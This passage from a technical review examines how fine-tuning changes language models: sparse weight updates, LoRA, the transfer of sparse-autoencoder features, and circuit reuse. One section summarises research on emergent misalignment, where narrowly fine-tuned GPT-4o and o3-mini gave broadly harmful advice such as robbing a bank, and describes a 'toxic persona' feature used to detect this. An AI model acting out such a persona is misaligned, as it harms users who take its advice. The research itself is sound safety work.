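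Their lowest figures, 36.3% and 38.4%, came from long RL runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with tasks in mathematics, code, science and other areas. Mukherjee and colleagues saw sparsity fall during a PRIME run and settle near 80%, and they took DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a sign that much longer training would make little difference. The long runs on the small model are evidence against this, although sparsity tends to be higher in larger models. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that sparsity keeps falling as RL continues. All these counts come from open models, and they are a poor guide to closed models whose developers may use far more RL.

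Still, if a developer releases a model in bfloat16, the weights that look unchanged are unchanged in the model people run, and a researcher who wants to reuse an explanation of those weights can rely on that. But the rounding results undermine the inference that RL needs only a small part of the network and has no effect on the rest.

### Why some stored weights change and others don't

Much of the difference between SFT and RL comes from their training data. In RL, a model trains on its own answers, to which it already assigns fairly high probability, so small adjustments are often enough. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answers that the model itself had written, 91.2% of its weights stayed the same. When the data for DPO was unlike the model's own output, only about 7% of the weights stayed the same. Many RL methods include a penalty for straying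 from the starting model, but it made almost no difference, with 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Knowing the source of the training answers therefore helps predict how many weights an adaptation will change.

Zhu and colleagues propose that the sparsity comes from a combination of three things. Training on the model's own answers keeps each step small, the structure of the pretrained weights steers the step away from the directions in which each matrix acts most strongly, and bfloat16 rounding hides the smallest changes. To support the claim about the pretrained weights, they compared five RL models trained from the same base with different data and methods, and found that the runs tended to change the same weights. In one layer's query matrix, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 43%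 expected by chance.

They also altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in a way that left the layers' outputs the same. In an attention head, one matrix produces the values V that the head passes on, and another, W_O, turns them into the head's output. Zhu and colleagues rotated both by the same matrix R, and the rotations cancel:

(V R)(W_O R)ᵀ = V R Rᵀ W_Oᵀ = V W_Oᵀ

In one of the two layers, they also shuffled the order of the heads. After RL, the positions that changed in these two layers overlapped with those that changed in an ordinary run no more than expected by chance. The overlap stayed high in the other layers.

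Zhu and colleagues conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights determines where the changes go. But rotating the weights also alters which individual weights are small, and the stored values of small weights change most easily. The result therefore also fits Miahi and Belilovsky's simpler account, in which the learning rate and rounding mostly explain which stored weights change. They calculate that, based on the sizes of the weights alone, rounding would hide 95 to 98% of the changes at each step.

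One optimiser can change hundreds of times as many weights as another, with little difference in performance. Adam, the standard choice, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so even a weight with tiny gradients moves by about the learning rate. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the step is proportional to the gradient, so such a weight barely moves. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with both optimisers. A common variant of Adam changed 8.70% of the weights and SGD changed 0.01%, but the models' average scores on six benchmarks were 55.6 and 55.8.

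In these studies, researchers learned which weights had changed only after training. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, tried to find the important weights beforehand. For each weight θ_i they estimated a quantity called the diagonal Fisher information,

F_i = E[(∂ log π(y | x) / ∂θ_i)²],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to an answer y for a prompt x, and E is an average over prompts and the model's own answers. F_i is high if a small change to the weight would strongly affect those probabilities. They prove that the average gradient g_i satisfies

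|g_i| ≤ s √F_i,

where s depends on the rewards in RL and, in SFT, on how far the example answers are from the model's own. If s is moderate, a weight with a low F_i can get only a small average push at each step.

Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "She drank a cup of" to explain why so many weights have a low F_i. A weight that favours words for liquids would raise the scores of "tea" and "coffee" together, so it would hardly affect the choice between them. Most of the probability goes to such similar continuations, and many weights affect them all similarly.

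They then let RL change only the 0.1% of weights in Qwen3-1.7B-Base that had the highest F_i at the start. The model improved 85% as much on mathematics problems as it did when every weight could change. With 5% of the weights, it improved 99% as much. Random sets of the same sizes did substantially worse, but Zhang and colleagues caution that more than one small set may be able to support the learning. Finding which weights changed therefore doesn't establish that the model's new skill is stored there.

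Two runs can also change the same weights in unrelated ways. *Sparsity Curse* compared the updates of two RL models at each layer and found them nearly orthogonal, meaning that their directions were almost unrelated. For example, the updates (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) are orthogonal even though they change the same four weights, so a list of the changed positions would be identical for both.

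### Few changes and low rank are different things

A merged LoRA update has a low rank but generally changes every entry of the matrix. For example, if B is the column (1, 2, 3) and A is the row (0.1, −0.2, 0.3), their product is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 |

All nine entries are nonzero, but the rank is 1 because every row is a multiple of A. Adding 0.1 to each of the three diagonal entries instead would change only three numbers, yet that update would have rank 3, the maximum for a 3×3 matrix.

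The gap widens with matrix size. In a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix, a rank-1 update generally changes all 16.8 million entries, except where rounding hides the change. A diagonal update changes only 0.02% of the entries but has full rank. A matrix with a merged LoRA adapter can therefore have more changed weights than one trained with full RL.

LoRA and full fine-tuning also change a weight matrix in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (2024) compares them using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions and ranks them by strength. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled no direction in the pretrained matrix. The paper calls these "intruder dimensions" and finds that they grow stronger as fine-tuning continues. Full fine-tuning produced none among the strongest directions. In LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on mathematics, LoRA's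 intruder dimensions disappeared at rank 2048, where its update closely resembled that of full fine-tuning.

These differences don't necessarily affect test scores. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that post-training uses far less data than pretraining. It argues that using a terabit of weights to represent what a model learned from a gigabit or a megabit of data seems wasteful. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the results, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, summarises the post's finding that, with the right settings, LoRA can match full fine-tuning while using about 67% of the computation. According to Zhu and colleagues, the post also found that even rank 1 can be enough in RL. They suggest this works because RL hardly alters the strongest directions of each matrix, but they claim it only for fairly short training.

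LoRA doesn't always match full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompts with responses or about 20 billion tokens of text. LoRA learned less of the new material but also lost less of what the base could already do. Differences in the amount of data and the settings may explain much of the disagreement with Thinking Machines. But even where the two methods score the same, an explanation of the base wouldn't cover a strong direction that the base didn't have.

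### What a count can and cannot show

A single artificial neuron is enough to show why the number of changed weights can mislead. Suppose it has one input x, an input weight of 1, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 2, and that it uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output is

y = 2 × max(0, x − 1).

For x = 3, the output is 4. Now double the input weight and the bias and halve the output weight:

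y = 1 × max(0, 2x − 2).

The output is still 4 for x = 3 and is unchanged for every other x, because doubling a number before applying ReLU has the same effect as doubling it afterwards. The neuron therefore behaves as before, even though all three of its numbers have changed. Changing only the original bias, from −1 to −3, would make the neuron detect something else, because it would be active only when x is above 3 instead of whenever x is above 1.

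The rotated attention heads in Qwen3-4B-Base are an example of the harmless kind of change in a real language model. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a perfectly balanced change by accident, but the example shows that a model can behave exactly as before even when 100% of the counted weights have changed. The change to the bias shows that changing only a few weights can make an important difference.

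Measuring how far the weights moved, instead of how many moved, is only a little more useful. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They tested many candidates on an image-classification network small enough to retrain many times. The total absolute change in the weights accounted for 34% of the variation in forgetting, and two more refined measures of weight change accounted for 58% each. A measure of how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task accounted for 96%. In language models the same measure accounted for 71%. These results concern forgetting, not internal mechanisms, but they suggest that the size of a weight change doesn't reliably indicate how much damage it does.

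Counting changed weights is most useful when it shows that a whole component is unchanged, because an explanation of the function that component computes still holds. But RL spreads its changes over nearly all the matrices, so unchanged components are rarer than the percentage of unchanged weights might lead one to expect. If 99% of all weights are unchanged and the changes fall at random, the chance that a neuron's 4,096 input weights are all unchanged is 0.99⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about one in 10¹⁸. At 99.99%, the level that SGD reached in Qwen3-8B, the chance is about two in three. Real changes cluster in certain rows and columns, so some neurons are more likely to be unchanged than these estimates imply.

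After fine-tuning, a neuron may receive different inputs even if its own weights haven't changed. Researchers therefore have to run both the base and the fine-tuned model and compare what happens inside them to find out whether the base's features drift or its circuits move to other components.

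## Whether features keep their meaning after fine-tuning

The easiest way to study the internals of a fine-tuned model is to reuse a sparse autoencoder (SAE) already trained on its base model. If the SAE still reconstructs the activations well, researchers don't have to train a new one for each fine-tuned version, and the labels on its features may still apply. In most of the open language models tested so far, the reconstruction is nearly as good as on the base model. It is harder to establish that the labels still apply, because an SAE can reconstruct an activation accurately from features whose labels are no longer correct.

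### Reusing the base's SAE

The first test, in 2024, covered three open pretrained models and their chat versions: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first generation of Gemma 2B. The researchers trained one SAE on each base model and another on each chat model, using ordinary text and a middle layer of the residual stream. They then spliced the SAEs into the chat models. Splicing replaces a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and the later layers then run on that reconstruction. If the reconstruction lacks information needed to predict the next token, the model's predictions get worse.

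The base model's SAE harmed the Mistral chat model's predictions only slightly more than the SAE trained on the chat model, though the base model's SAE used more features per token. The result for Qwen was similar. The base model's SAE also did about as well as the chat model's SAE on the Mistral chat model's own answers to instructions, though both reconstructed these less accurately than ordinary text.

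It failed in Gemma 2B, whose chat version had weights unusually far from those of the base, so an extreme distance between two models' weights seems to be a warning sign. In all three pairs, the SAEs also failed on a few very large activations, mostly at the start-of-text marker and at line breaks. These were less than 1% of all activations, but the errors spread through the later layers, so the researchers excluded these activations from most measurements.

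Training the base's SAE a little further on the chat model fixed the problem of large activations in Mistral. This took 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch, and the adapted SAE was about as accurate and used fewer features at a time. But further training also moves the directions in the dictionary, and the researchers didn't check how interpretable the adapted features were. Adapting an SAE this way saves most of the computation, but some features may need relabelling.

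A later project tested Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics and Gemma 2B fine-tuned for Python code. The results were very different.

| | Mistral-7B base | Tuned for mathematics | Gemma 2B base | Tuned for code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the base's SAE | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |
| Increase in loss after splicing | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Average number of active features | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |

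A variance explained of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always returning the average activation. At −10.27, its squared error is more than eleven times what it would be if it always returned that average. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemma, because its code version was fine-tuned from Google's instruction-tuned model and so was two rounds of fine-tuning away from the base. One reader of the results guessed that Google had trained the base and instruction-tuned models separately to imitate larger models. If so, the instruction-tuned model isn't a fine-tuned version of the base in the usual sense.

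The project also compared about 1,000 individual features from each SAE, measuring how strongly each was active on the same text before and after fine-tuning. The average correlation was 0.96 in Mistral and 0.39 in Gemma, although about a tenth of Gemma's features still had a correlation above 0.8. This comes closer to testing meaning than reconstruction does, because a label is largely a claim about when a feature is active. However, the text came from the SAEs' original training data and not from mathematics or code, where fine-tuning probably changed the models most.

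The average cosine similarity between the raw activations of the two models was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma, so a quick comparison of activations would have given a fair idea of which SAE would work. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.)

Gemma 2B looks like an exception even within its own family. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies SAEs trained on the base Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned version without retraining. It cites Google's technical report on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, for the finding that they transfer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) also found transfer in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. At five of the six layers tested, an SAE trained on the base model did as well in the instruction-tuned version as an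 SAE trained on that version. Their performance differed only at the deepest layer.

Some teams still train new SAEs for fine-tuned models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models even though the Qwen-Scope collection already covered the base models. One reason is that the tuned models are closer to what people use.

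### Feature drift

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) asked why the transfer works. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through each model's layers. Each SAE had 65,536 features and kept the 100 strongest for each token. The training data was 2 billion tokens of ordinary text.

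Galichin and colleagues changed one thing at a time to find out what makes the reconstruction worse. When they gave the base model chat conversations instead of ordinary text, the share of variance that its SAE failed to explain rose by about 5%. Replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Much of the loss therefore came from the change in text rather than from fine-tuning. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, even with only a quarter as many training tokens. Qwen2.5 showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the training data of its base models.

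The 2024 test had suggested a simple explanation, namely that the base and chat models have almost the same activations. Galichin and colleagues ran both models on identical text and found that this was often untrue. At the early, middle and late layers, 13.0%, 17.1% and 12.7% of the tokens had activations with a cosine similarity below 0.9 (these are medians across the six models). They then looked only at these divergent tokens and calculated an *explained ratio*,

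ER = (average of ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖²) / (average of ‖x_chat − x_base‖²),

where x_base and x_chat are the two models' activations for the same token. A ratio below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's own activation is. The ratios were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base's dictionary could describe much of what was different in the chat model.

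They also measured how many of the same features were active in both models:

overlap = (features active in both) / (features active in at least one)

Suppose 100 features are active in each model and 33 of them are active in both. Then 167 features are active in at least one model (100 + 100 − 33), and the overlap is 33/167, or about 0.2. Galichin and colleagues found overlaps between 0.1 and 0.5, or about 18 to 67 shared features out of 100. They call this *feature drift*, meaning that the features in the base's dictionary remain usable, but fine-tuning changes when they are active.

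The overlap figures are less dramatic than they look because they cover only tokens that Galichin and colleagues picked for their differing activations. The researchers don't report the overlap for the other 83 to 87% of tokens. Some turnover would also occur without any important change in the model. An SAE that keeps exactly 100 features will replace the 100th with the 101st when their scores change order, however small the difference. Measuring the overlap on ordinary tokens would show how much of the turnover to attribute to fine-tuning.

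An explained ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 also leaves much unexplained. Some of that is the error any SAE makes, but some could be new directions that the base's dictionary doesn't contain. Galichin and colleagues accept that drift doesn't account for everything fine-tuning does.

Galichin and colleagues then studied refusals in Gemma 2 2B. Instruction-tuned models decline harmful requests, which base models generally don't, and earlier research had found that a single direction in activation space largely controls this. Using the same base SAE for both models, they listed the 64 features in each that were most active on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only 5 features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's features had much the same effect on that model's refusals as removing the original direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of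 harmless requests. The base model's features had much weaker effects.

So features that already existed in the base model took on a new role in the chat model. They explain only part of refusal. The direction built from them had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the original refusal direction, so it accounts for about a quarter of the original's squared length (0.51² = 0.26). The rest could come from other base features or from something the dictionary lacks.

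### When the reconstruction holds and the labels don't

A dictionary can reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations perfectly even if its feature labels are wrong, because reconstruction only tests whether the dictionary's directions can be added up to give the activation. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct every point in the plane. Suppose the first direction stands for "animal" in a base model, and fine-tuning on insurance claims leads the model to use it for "claim about a pet". The reconstruction would still be perfect with the outdated label. To test a label, researchers have to look at the inputs that activate the feature in the fine-tuned model, and ideally change the feature and see how the output changes.

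The refusal features show why this matters for reuse. In the base model, most of them weren't among the features that responded most to harmful requests, so a researcher who labelled them from examples in that model would probably not have mentioned such requests. The labels might have been accurate for the base model but would still have left out the role that a safety reviewer of the chat model most wants to know about.

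Activations can also look stable while the features change a lot. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and used public SAEs to compare each result with the starting model. After 2,000 examples of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the raw activations at layer 22 of 26 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the feature strengths that the SAE computed from them had a similarity of only 0.557. At layer 7, the feature similarity was 0.874. Just fifty examples of how to call software tools lowered the feature similarity at layer 22 to 0.873.

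An example with invented numbers shows how both measurements can be right. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99, because the large first number dominates. An SAE can treat that number as a constant offset and encode only the rest, which is (1, 0) before fine-tuning and (0, 1) after. The similarity between these is 0, because one feature has switched off and another has switched on. High similarity between raw activations is therefore weak evidence that the same features are active.

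Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disturbed features with no obvious connection to the task, including some for narrow trivia. If that is common, researchers can't check only the labels that seem relevant to the training data. But the evidence is fairly indirect. Chopra found these features by pushing the original model's activations in the main directions of change and seeing which features switched on or off, then had a language model sort them by their existing descriptions. This assumes the descriptions were right, and all the evidence comes from one small model.

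*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems mainly changed a small subset of the features at one late layer, so researchers might need to recheck only a few labels. But a feature's meaning can change while its average activity stays the same, for example if it is active on 1% of tokens before fine-tuning and on a different 1% afterwards. Ranking features by how much their average activity shifted would miss this change.

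The clearest evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee preserved features comes from work on images. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that the dictionary for the base model, OpenAI's CLIP, "effectively collapses" after standard fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving the activations away from their original values, the activations stayed almost the same by a common measure of similarity. The base's SAE reconstructed them well, but the overlap in features was only 0.67.

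Tests of individual labels are rarer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identified a feature in a Gemma base model that tends to be active when the model's code is wrong. Its F1 score as an error detector, which is high only if it catches most errors and raises few false alarms, was 0.821 in the base and 0.772 in the instruction-tuned version. Strengthening another feature, associated with correct code, fixed 4.04% of failures in the base and 2.93% in the tuned version. Both features kept their roles but became somewhat less effective. Part of the decline may come from selection, since features chosen for scoring well in one model will tend to score a little worse in another.

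### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The best-known use of a base model's features to explain a fine-tuned version concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of about 6,000 examples, such as insecure code or incorrect advice on health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

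Wang and colleagues expected the concepts behind this behaviour to have formed in pretraining. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the pretrained GPT-4o and applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activity on 44 test prompts had risen most. Then they *steered* with each one, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model writes. They kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers when added in the original chat model and also reduced misalignment when subtracted in the fine-tuned versions.

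Wang and colleagues call the strongest of these features, number 10, a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that the model learns many characters during pretraining, and that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to make bad advice more likely. But that character's other habits then appear in answers to unrelated questions.

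Experiments with reinforcement learning support this. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers, it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a full example answer, so it could more easily strengthen a character the model already had than create an elaborate new one. The model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

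Unlike most studies of transfer, this one checked the label in more than one model. In the chat version of GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature was most active on offensive passages and on *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. These examples differ from those in the pretrained model but fit the same label. Steering with the feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. In the misaligned versions, subtracting the feature reduced the bad behaviour, so it still had the expected effect.

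The feature was also useful as a warning sign. The rise in its activity separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared only once the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

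This is strong evidence from a large commercial model that fine-tuning can change behaviour by amplifying features of the base, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning usually works this way. An SAE trained on the base can only find features in its dictionary, so this method would have missed a concept that arose during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also note that their case was easy, because the fine-tuning was brief and the behaviour was conspicuous and already known to them. They suggest that longer fine-tuning may require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both the base and the fine-tuned model.

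*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) builds on the method and tries to trace the features back to the training examples responsible. For each kind of training data, it lists the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most, then selects from them by hand using their written explanations. A wrong explanation could therefore rule out an important feature before anyone tests it.

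### Different SAEs for the same model

Everything so far takes the base's dictionary as given, but SAE training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, and a different seed leads to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026) measured how much the dictionaries differ in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, and used a matching algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with its best partner in the other. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

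SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained with different seeds on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored well on an automatic test. The nearest match in the other SAE was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

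This is a serious problem for anyone who trains one SAE on a base model and another on a fine-tuned version, then looks for features that appear in only one, because most of the differences could come from the seeds. Galichin et al. and Wang et al. avoid this by running one fixed SAE on both models, so any change in its features must come from the models or the text. However, their descriptions of the change still depend on that SAE's dictionary. Another seed might have split the toxic persona into several characters or merged it with one of the sarcastic ones.

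Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other SAEs. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. These figures look much better than those from Llama 3 8B, but the model and the SAEs were smaller and the matching rule was less strict.

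Removing stable features also harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Explanations of unstable features were more often about the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Stable features more often concerned phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings.

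Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. For example, the point (1, 2) in a plane is 1 × (1, 0) plus 2 × (0, 1), but it is also 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) plus 0.4 × (−0.8, 0.6). The two pairs have no direction in common, but they span the same plane. Similarly, the unstable features of different SAEs lay in much the same region of activation space, though hardly any matched individually.

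To check that this could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers note that this demonstrates a possible cause and doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

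They also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features were stable, but automatic explanations of them could still score highly. A convincing explanation is therefore not enough to show that the model learned a feature, and the same automatic methods could also mislead researchers who use them to relabel features in a fine-tuned version.

Better training reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In the GPT-2 experiments, about 8% of features remained unstable even after 10 billion tokens of training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an SAE can work well without reproducible features. The SAE's design makes a larger difference. Paulo and Belrose found that older SAEs, which use a penalty to limit the number of active features, were more stable than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and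 colleagues. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the older SAEs' features were unstable, but these SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tries to make features more consistent by also regularising the SAE's weights.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy, but they had to train several SAEs to do it. They pooled the features from different seeds, removed duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. For researchers who want to label a base once, the stable features are the obvious ones to label first. However, Gerasimov and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models they studied, so it is still unknown whether features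 that reappear across seeds are also more likely to keep their meaning after fine-tuning.

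## Whether circuits stay in place after fine-tuning

A feature can keep its meaning while fine-tuning changes which parts of the model write and read it. Anyone reusing an explanation of how the base model does a task therefore also needs to know whether fine-tuning preserves the circuits involved. Studies from 2023 and 2024 concluded that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing circuits, while more recent ones report that circuits change substantially, even on tasks the model already did well. The earlier and later studies measured different things, and the amount of change reported in the recent work is hard to interpret because the process of finding circuits is noisy.

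### Finding a circuit one connection at a time

*Path patching* copies an activation from a corrupted run into a clean one, like the interventions on whole components, but changes only one connection. For example, researchers can replace the output of head A, which is one term of the sum in the residual stream, only in the input to head B. Every other component still receives the clean value. If the answer changes, the connection from A to B matters. Components are the *nodes* of the circuit and connections are its *edges*.

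Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, score each path by

(p_patch − p_org) / p_org,

where p_org is the probability of the correct answer in the clean run and p_patch is its probability after the replacement. If patching one path lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.20, the score is −0.75 and the path belongs in the circuit. A path that lowers it only to 0.78 scores −0.025 and can be left out.

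Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, use a faster approximation called EAP-IG, which scores an edge as

|(e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ × average gradient of the loss|.

Here e_clean and e_corr are the signals the edge carries in the two runs, and the method averages the gradient over several points between them. An edge scores highly if its signal differs a lot between the runs and the loss is sensitive to that difference. Researchers keep the highest-scoring edges, perhaps 5% of the total, and disable the rest. The circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the full model's performance that remains.

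### Evidence that fine-tuning reuses the base's mechanisms

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small transformers whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count a letter in a string, almost always *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count the *b*s, using strings that often or always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. On those strings, the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*s, as before, and adding one.

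The original ability seems to have survived fine-tuning. When Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model lost the new skill and went back to counting *a*s. A linear classifier could still recover the number of *a*s from the residual stream. They call the small addition a *wrapper* around an intact ability. An explanation of the base's circuit would still be correct for such a model, but predicting the model's answer would also require an explanation of the wrapper.

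Jain and colleagues found something similar in models trained to write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models not to write plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, two of the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a model pretrained on stories without twists. After 30 training steps, the two had reached 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the other model. The researchers warn that fine-tuning on an unrelated task could remove a safety wrapper just as easily.

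These results depended on low learning rates. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. In a model whose counting circuit they had built by hand, a higher learning rate did change the attention pattern, provided that the number of *b*s could no longer be inferred from the number of *a*s.

Prakash and colleagues looked for reuse in Llama-7B, a language model that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes in statements such as "The apple is in Box F" and ended with "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The first three groups pass along the position of the correct object in the text, and the last uses that position to look up the object.

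They then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions, with all other heads disabled. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.97 in Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned on conversations. In two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, it was 0.89 with LoRA and 0.88 when all weights could change. Random sets of 72 heads got almost no answers right.

Prakash and colleagues' accuracy figures only partly support their conclusion that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism. Fine-tuning on arithmetic with LoRA raised the full model's accuracy on the boxes task from 66% to 82%, but the original 72 heads alone reached 73%. Those heads account for 7 of the 16 points gained, and the rest required other heads. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. They also treated every MLP as part of the circuit,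 so they couldn't have noticed a change in which MLPs mattered.

### Circuits that move during training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested the practice of finding a task's circuit before SFT and then training only the parts inside it. The practice makes sense only if that circuit contains the parts the task will depend on after fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to update all the weights of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which had only been pretrained. They used 15 datasets, including arithmetic, film reviews and factual questions. In most runs, they trained the model on one task while also trying to preserve its performance on others. Each run lasted 10 epochs (passes through the training data), with 20 observations of the circuit in each.

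Their nodes are individual weight matrices. For each edge they measure an effect I, which is how much the model's output scores change when they patch that edge. The *circuit distance* between the original weights θ and the fine-tuned weights θ′ is

CD = Σ |I_θ(edge) − I_θ′(edge)|,

summed over all edges. Take a circuit with three edges whose effects are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 before training and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 afterwards. The distance is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.0, and the third edge has largely taken over from the first.

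Suppose instead that training makes every edge 50% stronger, so the effects become 1.2, 0.75 and 0.15. The distance is 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.7, although the model relies on the same edges in the same proportions. Circuit distance therefore counts a strengthened circuit as one that has moved. Chen and colleagues divide the total by the largest range of effects they observed, which makes tasks easier to compare but doesn't separate strengthening from movement.

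The table gives some of their results for Mistral-7B. *Stability* is a second measure. To calculate it, they extract two circuits from the same weights, each using a random fifth of the data, and measure how well the two rankings of edges agree. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Task | Attention distance (×10⁻⁵) | MLP distance (×10⁻⁵) | Attention stability | MLP stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
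| Arithmetic | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Factual statements | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Film reviews | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
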